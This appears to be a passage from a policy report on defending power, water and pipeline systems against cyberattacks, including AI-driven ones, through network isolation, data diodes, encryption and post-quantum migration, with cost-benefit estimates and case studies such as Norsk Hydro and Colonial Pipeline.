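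There was also disagreement about whether to plan for the worst case. Highley complained that public discussion favoured catastrophic scenarios that were unlikely to occur. Manning's institute had helped develop a method that scores both the impact and the likelihood of an attack, and gives priority to systems that score high on both. The Idaho method ranks events by their consequences and mostly leaves out likelihood.

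Likelihood is a sensible guide to storms but a less reliable one to attackers, who look for whatever the utility has neglected. The institute's method takes into account the skill an attack requires, and AI is quickly making that skill easier to obtain. A score from 2016 could be badly wrong by 2026, while the equipment it applied to is still in service. Utilities still need to set priorities, because they can't remove every danger. But for equipment that will last decades, an estimate of the possible damage is likely to stay accurate longer than an estimate of who could cause it.

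MeriTalk reported that an earlier version of the bill passed the Senate while its companion was stuck in a House committee. The bill became law in December 2019 as section 5726 of that year's defence authorisation act. By then its supporters were describing it more cautiously. The Office of Senator Jim Risch (2019) spoke of replacing networked systems with "less complex connections" and no longer mentioned manual procedures.

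The law set up a modest two-year pilot programme at the national laboratories, with volunteers from the energy industry, to look for new kinds of weakness and evaluate ways to isolate and defend the most critical systems. The methods to be evaluated included analogue, purpose-built and physical controls. The 2016 bill would also have had the laboratories develop and implement such technology. Congress authorised $10 million for the pilot and $1.5 million for a working group and reports, and gave no agency any new power to regulate, according to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile.

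The pilot produced mostly guidance. The Department of Energy's *CESER’s Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force (SEI ETF) Shares Jointly-Developed Work* (2022) lists 20 new categories of weakness in control systems, a searchable table of more than 75 security standards, model network designs for the electricity industry, and a national strategy for cyber-informed engineering. The strategy, released in June 2022, recommends teaching the approach to engineers and applying it to energy infrastructure. People from 35 organisations took part.

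None of the listed results comes from a test of analogue or manual controls, the idea that had made the bill distinctive. The law required a final report to Congress, within two years of the first payment, on how feasible each method was. The Department of Energy's *Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force* describes that report as "coming soon". Congress exempted information shared in the pilot from disclosure, so the laboratories may have carried out tests that the public can't see. The public evidence from the pilot neither confirms nor refutes the case for "retro" controls.

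### How good is the evidence?

Utilities have shown interest in Idaho National Laboratory's method. The method began in 2016 with $300,000 of the laboratory's own money and a trial with the utility Florida Power and Light. Oberhaus, writing for the laboratory, calls the trial a success that fundamentally changed how the company operated its digital systems. Since 2018 the method has received more than $40 million in federal funding. The laboratory has carried out more than 35 training and security projects with large utilities and military sites, and 11 companies have licensed the method.

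These figures measure adoption and don't show how well the changes protect a site. Oberhaus writes that the projects ensure services can withstand "even the most forceful cyberattacks", but he reports no test that attacked a site before and after the changes. He also doesn't say how often the teams made an event impossible and how often they settled for detecting it. Security is one reason for the lack of detail, since a list of a utility's worst weaknesses would help an attacker. Major attacks are also rare, so a protected utility that has suffered no damage may simply not have been attacked.

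Culler and colleagues offer states a scoring system that gives a project one point if it relies entirely on digital protection and three if all its critical functions have manual overrides or other fail-safe devices. The scores are useful for comparing designs on paper, but they don't measure how well the designs work.

The evidence for individual controls is much better. Relief valves and overspeed trips have long records in industrial accidents, and they respond to pressure or speed in the same way whether a fault or an attacker caused it. But those records can't show how well the controls work against combinations of commands chosen to get past them.

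An experiment could help show which kinds of damage can be made impossible to cause remotely. Researchers would give skilled attackers, human and AI, full command of a plant's control system and ask them to cause the worst event they could. They would then add the engineered controls and let the attackers try again. The plant could be a small replica, but it would need real valves and wiring, because a simulation may leave out rust, blockages and forgotten bypasses.

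## How is a vital system cut off, and what still gets through?

A flow switch limits the harm an attacker can do with a dosing pump. If the plant also disconnects the pump's controller from every outside network, a remote attacker can't command the pump. *CI Fortify*, a guide the Australian Signals Directorate published in July 2026 with partners in the United States, Britain and Canada, explains how to disconnect vital systems while keeping the service running.

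### From an inventory to a tested plan

Under the guide, an operator first identifies its vital systems and its critical customers, such as military bases and other utilities. It then works out how much service those customers need, perhaps in megawatts or in gallons of water a day. An isolated plant may perform worse than a connected one, so the operator needs this figure to judge whether the plant is still delivering enough.

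Next, the operator groups its equipment by importance and exposure to attack, so that a safety controller doesn't share a network segment with an office printer. It maps every connection to the vital systems and records who owns each end, what passes through, how long the service could run without the connection and whom to call at the other end. Engineers then build the points where staff will cut the connections, and the operator writes and tests a plan for cutting them.

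The guide describes a fictional electricity transmission company that disconnects in five stages. The cuts in the table below come from the guide, and the last column adds their likely effects.

| Stage | What the company cuts | Likely effect on its staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remote workers' access to the control systems | Engineers have to travel to the site |
| 2 | Remote access from computers on the company's own premises | Staff have to use terminals inside the control network |
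| 3 | Every link between the control systems and other company systems | Staff pass on schedules and production figures by hand or telephone |
| 4 | Less important links to other companies' control systems | Operators telephone some of their neighbours on the grid |
| 5 | Every remaining outside link | The control centre runs its vital systems alone |

The company first cuts the links it can most easily spare, such as remote logins. These are also among the routes attackers have used most, so the early stages may improve security a lot with little disruption. The last links it cuts are those that help it coordinate with the rest of the grid.

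The guide tells companies to decide in advance what will trigger each stage. This matters more against a faster attacker. The quickest AI agent to break into AISI's Zero Energy network needed a little over five hours, so a company that notices an intruder in the evening and waits for a morning meeting may be too late. It would be safer to let the shift supervisor carry out the first stages without asking anyone, since a false alarm would cause only some inconvenience.

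An AI agent attacking a plant usually runs on powerful computers elsewhere, so disconnecting the plant stops the agent from sending commands. But code it has already installed can keep acting without instructions, as Stuxnet did. Staff therefore have to use the period of isolation to find and rebuild infected systems.

### Services the plant borrows from the office

A plant may stop working when someone cuts its link to the office, because its computers depend on services that run there. The Australian Signals Directorate lists the usual ones. Operators may log in through the company's central directory of accounts, and the control server may use an office system to look up other machines' addresses. The office may also supply the correct time and the digital certificates that the plant's machines use to recognise each other.

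These services fail at different speeds. An operator who starts a shift after the cut may be unable to log in that day. A certificate that expires in two months causes no trouble until then. Clocks drift gradually, and one with an error of 20 parts per million gains or loses

0.00002 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.7 seconds a day.

That makes no difference to a pump, but engineers comparing records from two substations after a fault may need the timestamps to agree within about a millisecond. A test that disconnects the plant for an afternoon might reveal the login problem but miss the others.

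Some dependencies matter only after something breaks. Staff at the smaller Polish heat plant recovered quickly because they could reload their control programs from backups. They would have struggled if the backups had been on an office server they had just disconnected. A plant may also run its control software on the same physical machine as office software, so there is no cable between them to unplug. And if the office network controls the plant's cooling or backup power, an attacker on that network could shut down an isolated control room without sending it any messages.

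The remedy is to give the plant its own accounts, clock, backups and other essential services. The guide recommends testing the isolation of all vital systems, because one system may pass its test only by relying on another that is still connected. It also recommends that operators keep a paper copy of the plan. Even a full test would miss some dependencies, because in a real crisis many utilities would compete for the same contractors, fuel and treatment chemicals.

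Staff also have to check that an isolated system stays isolated, because somebody may plug in the wrong cable or restore an old route by mistake. The guide suggests that monitoring tools regularly try to reach the vital network from outside and alert staff if an attempt succeeds.

### What each barrier depends on

Plants that are still connected rely on partial barriers. The table ranks the common ones roughly from weakest to strongest against a remote attacker.

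| Barrier | What it depends on | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual networks and access lists | Settings in shared switches and routers | An attacker who gains control of those devices |
| Firewall | Sound software and correct rules | An unknown flaw, a stolen login or a careless rule |
| Encryption over a carrier's line | Mathematics, secret keys and sound equipment at both ends | A new algorithm, a stolen key or a hijacked endpoint |
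| Data diode | Hardware that can't transmit in the other direction | Someone on site who bypasses it, or harmful data sent in the permitted direction |
| No shared equipment and no link | The absence of a network path | People, portable devices and hidden radios |

A virtual network lets one switch carry both office and plant traffic. The switch labels each message and delivers it only to machines in the matching group. This costs little because the company can use equipment it already owns, but the separation exists only in the switch's settings. The guide calls such controls "minimally effective" and accepts them only as an interim measure. Telecommunications companies often separate their customers' traffic with similar labels, which don't encrypt it. Some companies use a central program to configure all their network devices, and an attacker who takes over that program could undo the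 separation everywhere.

A firewall inspects traffic and blocks whatever its rules forbid. But it runs complex software, and finding flaws in software is what a far more capable attacker would do best. The intruders at the Polish wind and solar farms got in through the firewall.

### How a data diode works

A typical data diode sends data along an optical fibre, with a light source at the plant's end and only a light sensor at the outside end. The sensor can't send light back, so an attacker at the outside end can't transmit to the plant, however well it understands the software.

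Ordinary network software doesn't work across such a link because it needs the receiver to confirm that data has arrived. Diodes therefore usually have a computer on each side. The one inside the plant confirms receipt to the plant's machines and sends the data across the fibre. The one outside reassembles it and passes it on. The guide warns that a badly deployed diode may drop these exchanges and disrupt the plant's work.

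The outside computer can't ask for lost data again, so the inside one may send everything several times. If each message has a one in 1,000 chance of getting lost, and losses are independent, the chance of losing all three copies is

0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000000001,

or one in a billion. Losses aren't independent if the outside computer is off for ten minutes, so the plant should also keep its own records.

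An outward-facing diode suits alarms, equipment readings and security logs as well as production reports. It can stay in place during a long isolation, so outside specialists can monitor the plant without being able to control it. But malware inside the plant could still send secrets out through the diode.

An inward-facing diode lets data in but not out, so a plant could receive weather forecasts or market schedules without leaking its secrets. But an incoming file may contain malware, so an inward-facing diode offers little protection against hijacking.

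A dispatcher who opens a breaker remotely needs the order to go in and the confirmation to come out. The company could install two diodes facing in opposite directions, but an attacker could use the pair much like an ordinary cable. The company could add a simple device that accepts only a few messages, such as a request for between 100 and 400 megawatts. That might be a good design, but the protection would then come from the device's limits, and the attacker could still send any order within them.

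### Routes that bypass the network

Isolation makes removable media more important, because staff still have to move files in and out. The guide lists infected media among the risks of isolation and notes that the machines used to scan them may stop receiving updates. Scanners are also better at recognising known malware than code that an AI has written for one plant. Staff can reduce the risk by accepting only simple data files and blocking the ports on machines that don't need them.

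A vendor's laptop can be a greater risk than a USB stick, because a technician plugs it directly into the controller and may have used it on a hotel's wireless network the night before. A plant can avoid this risk by keeping its own laptop on site and making visiting technicians use it.

Software updates can carry an attack to plants that the attacker has never visited. In 2014, researchers found that hackers had planted malware in the software that three makers of industrial equipment offered for download. In 2020, about 18,000 customers of the US company SolarWinds installed an update in which Russian hackers had hidden a back door. A digital signature lets customers check who approved an update, but not whether it is harmless. The SolarWinds update had a valid signature because the hackers had inserted their code before the company signed it.

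An attacker could also tamper with equipment before delivery. Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported in May 2025 that US experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese-made solar inverters and batteries. The devices may have had an innocent purpose. But hidden code can also be triggered without a radio, by a date or a particular sensor reading.

In 2000, Vitek Boden used a radio to attack the sewage system of Maroochy Shire, Australia. He had worked for the company that installed the controls, so he knew the system and had suitable equipment. He repeatedly sent false commands from his car, releasing about 800,000 litres of raw sewage into parks and waterways. Unplugging the office network would not have stopped him. Staff can find forgotten modems and wireless sensors only by inspecting the equipment and searching for radio signals.

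An honest employee can also let an attacker in, for example by connecting a cable at the request of a caller who claims to be from the vendor. But the attacker would have to deceive somebody at each plant, whereas one successful attack on a vendor can send a malicious update to hundreds of plants. Updates and compromised equipment are therefore probably the most valuable routes for an attacker that wants to strike many sites at once. A utility can test each update on a spare controller and then at a few sites before installing it everywhere, but code that waits a year before acting would pass both tests.

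A team at Ben-Gurion University in Israel has also sent data from isolated computers without any network hardware, using heat, fan noise and radio emissions from computer memory. Heat carried up to 8 bits an hour across 40 centimetres, and fan noise carried up to about 900 bits an hour. Radio emissions from memory reached about 1,000 bits a second over a few metres. At these speeds, a one-megabyte file would take about 114 years by heat, a year by fan noise and a little over two hours by radio.

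All these methods require malware on the isolated computer and a receiver nearby. An attacker who has both in place might use the methods to steal a password, but most utilities should address the risk from USB sticks first.

### Encryption where isolation is impossible

An electricity company that runs a thousand substations from one control centre has to keep the links between its own sites while cutting those to everyone else. If it owns the fibre between its sites, it can reserve some strands for vital systems or send their data on a separate wavelength of light. Otherwise it has to rent lines from a carrier whose equipment it doesn't control.

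The guide tells operators to treat every carrier as potentially hostile and to encrypt what they send. A device at one end scrambles each message and adds a check value that depends on a secret key. The device at the other end discards any message whose check value is wrong. An attacker inside the carrier's network can't read the messages or forge new ones unless the encryption is broken.

An attacker can still block encrypted messages between sites, so each site has to be able to run safely when its link fails. Encryption also can't help if the attacker takes over a site, because a hijacked substation holds valid keys and the other sites may accept its messages as genuine. In Poland, attackers moved from a hacked wind farm to a heat plant across a network that both used. The company should therefore limit which sites can contact each other and what each can order the others to do.

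The guide says never to rely on the encryption built into OT devices and to use a dedicated device instead. A dedicated device is also easier to replace than a controller, and this became a significant advantage in December 2026.

### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in widely used cryptography, found in separate tests of models they had not released. The companies are keeping their methods secret. Both now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027. They had expected the work to take several more years.

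The US government had already revealed part of the news on 2 December, when the NSA and two other agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned. But the NSA told the owners of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. A day later, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Whitehouse expected it to remain out of criminals' reach.

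Nobody has officially named the algorithms. Most speculation concerns public-key cryptography, which lets two machines agree on a secret key over an open line and lets a manufacturer sign its software. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptographer Valsorda (2026) infers from the methods the NSA wants removed that the widely used 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought".

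The computer scientist Steven Bellovin reads the advice similarly in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026). The NSA still accepts RSA, an older public-key method, with keys of at least 3,072 bits, which suggests to him that AI has made no progress on factoring large numbers. RSA's security probably depends on factoring being hard.

The inference is plausible but unconfirmed. Matishak and Martin (2026) point out in *Feds* that the NSA's guidance doesn't describe any of the listed methods as broken or weakened, and that none of them was approved for these networks anyway. In *Accelerating our post-quantum transition*, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, assumes that well-resourced states may now be able to break at least one widely used public-key system.

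The post-quantum replacements appear sound for now. On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the kind of mathematics behind the main standards, but an IBM cryptographer quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* said that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to carry it out. NIST (2026) reviewed the research and remains confident in its standards.

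New cryptography can fail too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that an AI model had helped researchers significantly weaken HAWK, a signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. No production system was affected, but a utility shouldn't assume that the algorithms it buys in 2026 will last 30 years.

### Equipment that may outlast its cryptography

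Bellovin cautions that the NSA's concerns differ from most people's, since it has secrets to protect for 75 years or more. Most of a utility's messages lose their value much sooner. A record that a breaker opened, for example, is of little use 20 years later. But recorded traffic may reveal a plant's layout and settings, which can stay accurate for as long as the equipment is in service.

Forged signatures are a more urgent danger. An attacker who could forge a manufacturer's signature might get a controller to accept malicious firmware (the device's basic built-in software). The attacker might also impersonate an authorised engineer at a secure gateway. Whitehouse's assurance about criminals should not reassure a power company much, because it has most reason to fear attacks by states.

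A controller's maker may have built the method for checking signatures into the hardware. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) quotes the NSA's warning that such algorithms "may be difficult to update throughout a device’s operational lifetime". Adding a stronger signature doesn't help if the device still accepts the old kind. Xataka's *Casi todo Internet ya cifra para la era cuántica* makes this point about routers and cars, and it applies equally to controllers.

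Official deadlines for replacing quantum-vulnerable cryptography fall well within the life of equipment on sale now, some of which could still be in use in the 2050s. The NCSC wants organisations to complete their highest-priority changes by 2031 and the rest by 2035, ITPro reports. The US government has set deadlines of 2030 for key agreement and 2031 for signatures on its most important systems, and 2035 for completing the migration. NIST intends to retire vulnerable algorithms faster but has given no new dates, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*.

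Buyers can avoid much of this problem by requiring post-quantum protection in the purchase contract, with enough spare memory and processing power for later algorithms. The NSA advises this, according to MeriTalk's summary in *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. A maker could also have each device require two signatures based on different mathematics, so that an attacker would have to break both.

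Unlike a public website, a utility can avoid public-key cryptography on the links to its substations. It knows all of them, so staff can deliver a secret key to each one by hand. One short key can protect a link for years, which makes this far more practical than delivering one-time pads, but the utility still has to guard and replace the keys.

Old equipment is harder to protect. The NSA wants owners to isolate and monitor systems that they can't fix immediately, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. A single plant may be able to do that, but a dispersed network uses encryption because it can't isolate its sites. Its owner can replace the dedicated encrypting devices, which makes it harder for an outsider to deliver a forged update. But the old controllers behind those devices would still accept a forged update from a technician's laptop, unless they have a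 key switch set to "run".

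## What does isolation cost?

A plant that cuts its outside links has to replace whatever those links provided. Its owner has to build private versions of networks and services the plant used to share, and pay people to do work that a computer or a remote operator used to do. The plant may also lose savings from electricity markets, help from vendors and neighbours, and some of its protection against hackers.

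The cost of building the ability to isolate is the hardest to find. The Australian Signals Directorate acknowledges that operators will need time and money to do this, but its CI Fortify guide contains no prices. The value of being connected is better documented, because utilities and market operators publish estimates of it to justify their own spending.

### Duplicate networks and local services

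An isolated plant needs its own switches, servers, login accounts and backups. Richard Forno of the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, says in CSO Online's *CISA pushes critical infrastructure operators to prepare to work in isolation* (2026) that this means keeping "a ton of resources on hot standby". He expects many companies not to pay for it. James Winebrenner, whose company sells network security, adds that most operators can't list the outside firms they depend on. They would have to pay for an inventory of those firms before they knew what to duplicate.

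The cost also depends on how long the isolation has to last. Australia wants operators to be able to run their vital systems in isolation for three months, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *New guidance to help fortify Australia’s critical infrastructure*. CISA's target is weeks to months without vendor support, remote monitoring or cloud tools, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *CISA’s “CI Fortify” Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026). A plant might get through a weekend with a telephone list and some overtime, but for three months it would need a stock of spare parts and engineers who can make repairs without the vendor.

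EPB, the electricity company in Chattanooga, Tennessee, shows why a second network can be expensive. It spent $48.4 million on automatic switches for its power lines, not including the fibre-optic network that connects them, which it already owned and used for all its grid communications. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ICE Calculator Case Study Overview* (2015) notes that EPB could have charged a small part of the network's cost to the switches, but couldn't have built a robust network for that amount. A utility that builds a network only for its vital systems can't share the cost with other users. Using spare strands in fibre it already owns would be much cheaper, because it would pay mainly for new equipment at each end.

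### Staff and travel

A week has 168 hours, so it takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each to keep one person on site around the clock, or about five after allowing for holidays and illness. Assuming, for illustration, that each costs the employer $100,000 a year, staffing one site costs about $500,000 a year and staffing 200 substations costs about $100 million. This expense explains why utilities would rather send crews out when something goes wrong.

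Sending out a crew costs little. EPB estimates that it saves about $150 per outage when its switches work automatically and nobody has to drive out. Customers bear most of the burden because they have to wait for power to return.

In July 2012 a storm damaged 56 of EPB's feeders, the lines that carry power from substations to neighbourhoods. The automatic switches restored about 41,000 customers in under five minutes. EPB estimated that crews working by hand would have needed three hours per feeder, and it had ten crews:

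56 × 3 ÷ 10 = 16.8 hours.

Oak Ridge used 16.8 hours as the average wait without automation and calculated that the switches had saved customers $23 million in that storm. That estimate is probably too high, because 16.8 hours is roughly when the last crews would have finished. If each feeder had come back on as soon as its crew was done, the average wait would have been about ten hours.

Manual work also requires equipment that people can operate by hand and staff who know how to use it. According to Fairley, Ukraine's 2015 blackout was short because the grid had fairly little automation. A more automated utility would have to pay for manual switches and regular drills to recover as fast.

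### What a connection is worth

In an ordinary year, EPB's switches save its customers an estimated $26.8 million and cost $5.6 million. The average customer's time without power fell from 112 minutes a year to 62. About two-thirds of the saving goes to some 5,300 large businesses, while households save roughly $4 a year each. Pacific Gas & Electric in California automated about 30 percent of its circuits for $194 million and gained an estimated $828.8 million in avoided outages, according to T&D World's *Real-Time Grid Automation Vs. Power Interruptions*.

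But isolation need not destroy these benefits. EPB's switches communicate over the company's own fibre, so EPB could in principle cut their links to its office network, the internet and its vendors without losing the automation. It would lose the savings only if it also cut the links between its own sites. The figures are therefore a strong argument against running a whole grid by hand, but a much weaker one against disconnecting it from outside networks.

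A regional electricity market, by contrast, can't work without links to other organizations. In the western United States, utilities trade through a real-time market run by the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which manages most of California's grid. CAISO's *Western Energy Imbalance Market Q3 benefits total $12m* (2015) describes how the market moves power between areas every five minutes, so that cheap electricity in one can replace expensive electricity in another. Its members saved $1.62 billion in 2025, according to CAISO's *Western Energy Imbalance Market Surpasses $8 Billion in Total Benefits Since Inception* (2026).

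CAISO's *Western Energy Markets Quarterly Benefits Report debuts with first Extended Day-Ahead Market* (2026) gives each member's savings for April to June 2026. The middle column below contains those figures, and the other two contain estimates based on savings continuing at the same rate.

| Utility | One week | Three months | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| NV Energy (Nevada) | $5.6 million | $72.2 million | $289 million |
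| Seattle City Light | $1.2 million | $15.1 million | $60 million |
| Turlock Irrigation District (California) | $62,000 | $810,000 | $3.2 million |

Seattle could leave the market for a week during an emergency and lose about as much money as a moderately expensive repair would cost. Leaving permanently would cost it fifty times as much every year. The real losses might be smaller, because an isolated utility could still arrange some trades by telephone. CAISO also has an interest in showing that its market works well.

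MISO, which runs the grid across much of the central United States, estimates that it provided its members with more than $5 billion in benefits in 2024, according to Great River Energy's *MISO’s value proposition exceeds $5 billion in 2024*. Of that, $881 million to $974 million came from efficient dispatch and reserves, which need live data. Members gained another $2.9 billion to $3.9 billion by sharing power stations so that each could build fewer. A utility that cuts its data links for a week keeps most of the benefit of sharing, since power lines still connect it to its neighbours. If the isolation were permanent, the neighbours might stop counting on its power stations, and all of them might have to build more.

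The cost of losing remote fault-finding is harder to estimate. A vendor who could have diagnosed a broken turbine controller in an hour may have to fly in, and the plant loses production in the meantime. Forecasts are easier to replace, because staff can receive them by telephone or through a one-way link. Neighbouring utilities can also coordinate by telephone, but this takes more people, and they have to agree on the arrangements before a crisis.

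### Security that isolation takes away

Isolated systems miss software updates. This matters less while no outsider can reach them, but it becomes dangerous when staff reconnect them. A plant that reconnects after three months is missing three months of patches, and attackers have had up to three months to study the flaws those patches fix. Staff should install the missing updates before reconnecting, which may mean another outage.

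The plant also loses outside monitoring unless it has a one-way link to send out its logs. A small operator may depend on an outside company to notice intruders, so isolation could leave nobody watching for malware already inside.

No one has published a monetary estimate of these losses, but they reduce the benefit of isolation. If isolation prevents nine in ten remote attacks but makes an infected USB stick twice as likely to succeed, the utility's overall risk of a successful attack falls by less than 90%. The losses are greatest under permanent isolation, because missed updates accumulate for years.

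### Norsk Hydro, 2019

On 19 March 2019, criminals encrypted computers throughout Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company. Hydro cut its plants off from the company network and kept running them by hand where it could.

A week later, the company's energy and alumina businesses were running normally. Its smelters and rolling mills were too, but with more manual work. The division that presses aluminium into shapes for customers was producing at 70 to 80 percent of its usual rate. Its unit that makes parts for buildings was "almost at a standstill", according to Security Affairs' *Norsk Hydro estimates losses between $35M*.

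The difference probably comes from how much each business relied on office computers. A smelter makes much the same metal every day, so experienced staff can run it without them. Staff at a factory that makes hundreds of different parts need to know who ordered what. If this explanation is right, a water works is like the smelter, and an electricity company that changes its output every five minutes is more like the parts factory.

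Hydro (2019) estimated that the first full week after the cyberattack cost it 300 million to 350 million kroner ($35 million to $41 million), mostly in lost sales and profit in its shaped-metal division. ProgramBusiness' *Norsk Hydro sees 52 million hit cyberattack* reports that the division sold 333,000 tonnes in the quarter, down from 362,000 a year earlier, although the company had already planned a decrease. Hydro later put the total cost at around 800 million kroner, so more than half came after the first week.

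The total includes cleaning and rebuilding Hydro's computers, which would have been necessary anyway. Manual operation therefore cost less than 800 million kroner, and for the smelters it may have meant little more than tired staff.

### Colonial Pipeline, 2021

Colonial Pipeline carries about 45 percent of the fuel used on the US East Coast. Criminals encrypted its office computers after getting in with a password for an old remote-access account that didn't require a second proof of identity. The company discovered the attack on 7 May 2021 and stopped the pipeline about an hour later, according to Argus Media's *Colonial Pipeline acted quickly after hack*.

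Colonial Pipeline's control room supervisor ordered the shutdown to keep the malware from spreading to the computers that control the pipeline, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Senators query Colonial Pipeline CEO about cyberattack shutdown*. When Colonial's chief executive, Joseph Blount, testified a month later, investigators had found no sign of intruders in those computers. He told senators that even a one percent chance of intruders there would have justified the shutdown, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 117-429*.

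Colonial could disconnect quickly but couldn't keep running, so it did not achieve isolation in the full sense. The pipeline stayed shut from Friday until the following Wednesday. Colonial ran small sections by hand and considered doing the same everywhere, but its operations team concluded that repairing the office systems the pipeline depended on would be quicker. Blount said many of the people who knew how to run the pipeline manually had retired or soon would.

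Colonial still needed staff while its pipeline was stopped. The company kept the fuel under pressure so that it could restart quickly, and workers read the gauges in person. Others drove more than 29,000 miles along the 5,500-mile route to check for sabotage, because nobody knew at first whether the attack was only digital.

During the Colonial Pipeline shutdown, drivers panic-bought fuel, and Senator Josh Hawley said nearly 16,000 filling stations ran out. But the University of Kansas' *Cyberattack on Colonial Pipeline affected gas prices far less than initially reported* (2021) says the economists Tsvetan Tsvetanov and Srishti Slaria found that the shutdown raised petrol prices in the affected areas by only about 4 cents a gallon. Most of the increase came after the pipeline reopened. Across the 100 million gallons Colonial normally carries each day, 4 cents a gallon would come to $4 million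 a day.

That is a small sum for losing almost half of a region's fuel supply, but the extra 4 cents leaves out other costs, such as those to drivers who found the pumps empty and may have missed a day's work. Storage tanks and extra truck deliveries also eased the shortage, and they might not have lasted a second week. Blount worried most about ambulances and other emergency services.

The US pipeline safety regulator proposed a penalty in 2022, arguing that Colonial's lack of a communication plan had made the shortages worse. The law firm Vinson & Elkins objects in *PHMSA Suggests Operators Should Be Prepared to Operate Sophisticated Pipelines Manually* that the regulator did not make clear whether forcing a company into manual operation would make anyone safer. The objection has some force, because staff who rarely run a pipeline by hand may cause a leak. Regular practice would reduce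 that risk but add to operating costs.

### Why small water utilities are different

A small utility spreads its fixed costs over fewer people. An engineer who costs $100,000 a year adds 10 cents per person to annual bills in a city of a million. In Braham, the Minnesota town of about 1,700 whose pump stopped in July 2026, the same engineer would add $59 per person. A town that size cannot afford a duplicate control centre or a team to watch the network all night.

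But a small water works may also have much less to lose by disconnecting. It doesn't sell electricity every five minutes, its tanks give it hours to respond, and its pumps may be a short drive apart. Some towns might only need to remove a modem to disconnect permanently. If a worker then spent an extra hour a day visiting the pumps, at $50 an hour, that would cost $18,250 a year, or about $11 per person in a town the size of Braham.

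Other towns share one part-time operator with their neighbours, and their pump houses may be an hour apart. The remote link does the work of an employee they can't afford. An alarm that phones the operator when a tank runs low, but can't receive commands, would preserve much of the benefit, though the operator would still have to drive out to fix the problem.

The possible damage is also smaller, so expensive protection is hard to justify for any one town. But attackers targeted more than 100 US water systems in July 2026, and one town's budget doesn't reflect the value of preventing a hundred failures at once.

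### Permanent or on-demand isolation?

An invented example shows how a large utility could compare the two. Suppose it has a 3 percent chance each year of suffering an attack that causes $10 billion in damage, about the size GovAI suggests as a threshold for extra precautions. The expected loss is

0.03 × $10 billion = $300 million a year.

Permanent isolation reduces the chance to 1 percent. Some risk remains because of insiders, infected updates and USB sticks. The expected loss falls to $100 million, a saving of $200 million. If permanent isolation costs $150 million a year, including lost market savings, the utility comes out $50 million ahead.

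On-demand isolation costs only $40 million a year, because the utility stays in the market and keeps its remote links in normal times. It prevents the same losses, but only if operators disconnect before the damage. If *p* is the chance that they do, the yearly net benefit is

*p* × $200 million − $40 million.

If the chance of disconnecting in time, *p*, is 80 percent, on-demand isolation is worth $120 million a year, much more than permanent isolation. The two are worth the same when *p* is 45 percent, and on-demand isolation is worth nothing when *p* is 20 percent.

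A faster attacker lowers *p*. Colonial took about an hour to stop its pipeline after finding the ransomware. That would be fast enough against an AI agent that needs five hours to cross an office network, if somebody noticed the agent within the first four. Better monitoring would therefore raise *p* more than a faster switch would, at least until attacks take minutes.

Operators can also disconnect before anyone detects an intruder, for example when a war seems likely. Suppose that each day of isolation costs $1 million and that the utility isolates itself for 30 days a year as a precaution. If this raises *p* from 20 to 80 percent, the net benefit is

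$160 million − $40 million − $30 million = $90 million,

which is still better than permanent isolation. It would not help against a surprise attack or code planted earlier.

The choice also depends on the yearly loss that successful isolation would prevent. The table varies only that loss and keeps the costs the same.

| Loss prevented per year | Permanent isolation | On-demand, 80% in time | On-demand, 20% in time |
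|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | −$50 million | $40 million | −$20 million |
| $200 million | $50 million | $120 million | $0 |
| $500 million | $350 million | $360 million | $60 million |

Permanent isolation costs more than it saves when isolation would prevent only $100 million in losses. When it would prevent $500 million, on-demand isolation is better than permanent isolation only if operators have at least a 78 percent chance of acting in time. A utility facing larger losses therefore has less reason to rely on its staff to react quickly enough.

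A utility may also have to change its decision while the equipment is still in use. If *p* falls steadily from 80 to 20 percent over 20 years as attackers improve, permanent isolation becomes the better choice after about 12 years. A utility can prepare by paying for physical separation now, since both kinds of isolation need it. It could then stay connected as long as its staff could plausibly act in time, and later disconnect permanently without rebuilding the plant.

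An operator can also isolate some systems permanently and others only during an attack. A safety controller earns nothing from the electricity market, so isolating it permanently costs little. It may also have only seconds to prevent damage, so isolating it once an attack has begun may be too late. The system that adjusts a power station's output is worth much more when connected. If good engineered controls protect the station's machinery, staff could leave that system connected until an attack began.

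### What the sum leaves out

The example includes only financial costs. Texas health officials attributed 246 deaths to the winter storm of February 2021, when millions of homes lost power. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at more than $13 million when it assesses safety rules, so a similar death toll would add over $3 billion to the losses from a $10 billion event. Some people would reject this conversion and argue that a utility should prevent those deaths even if the costs exceeded the calculated benefits.

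The example also leaves out other utilities. A blackout that starts in one company's area can spread, and the neighbours' losses don't appear in that company's accounts. This makes isolation more valuable to the region than to the utility paying for it. But many utilities might isolate themselves in the same crisis, and they would all stop trading just when the grid most needed coordination. A week of isolation could then cost far more than a week's market savings.

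The 3 percent is the least reliable number, because nobody can calculate the chance of such an attack from past cases. A utility can still calculate the break-even point. At the costs assumed here, permanent isolation pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of a $10 billion attack by more than 1.5 percentage points. On-demand isolation that works four times in five has to lower that chance by only half a point.

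## What can be done about equipment that cannot be isolated?

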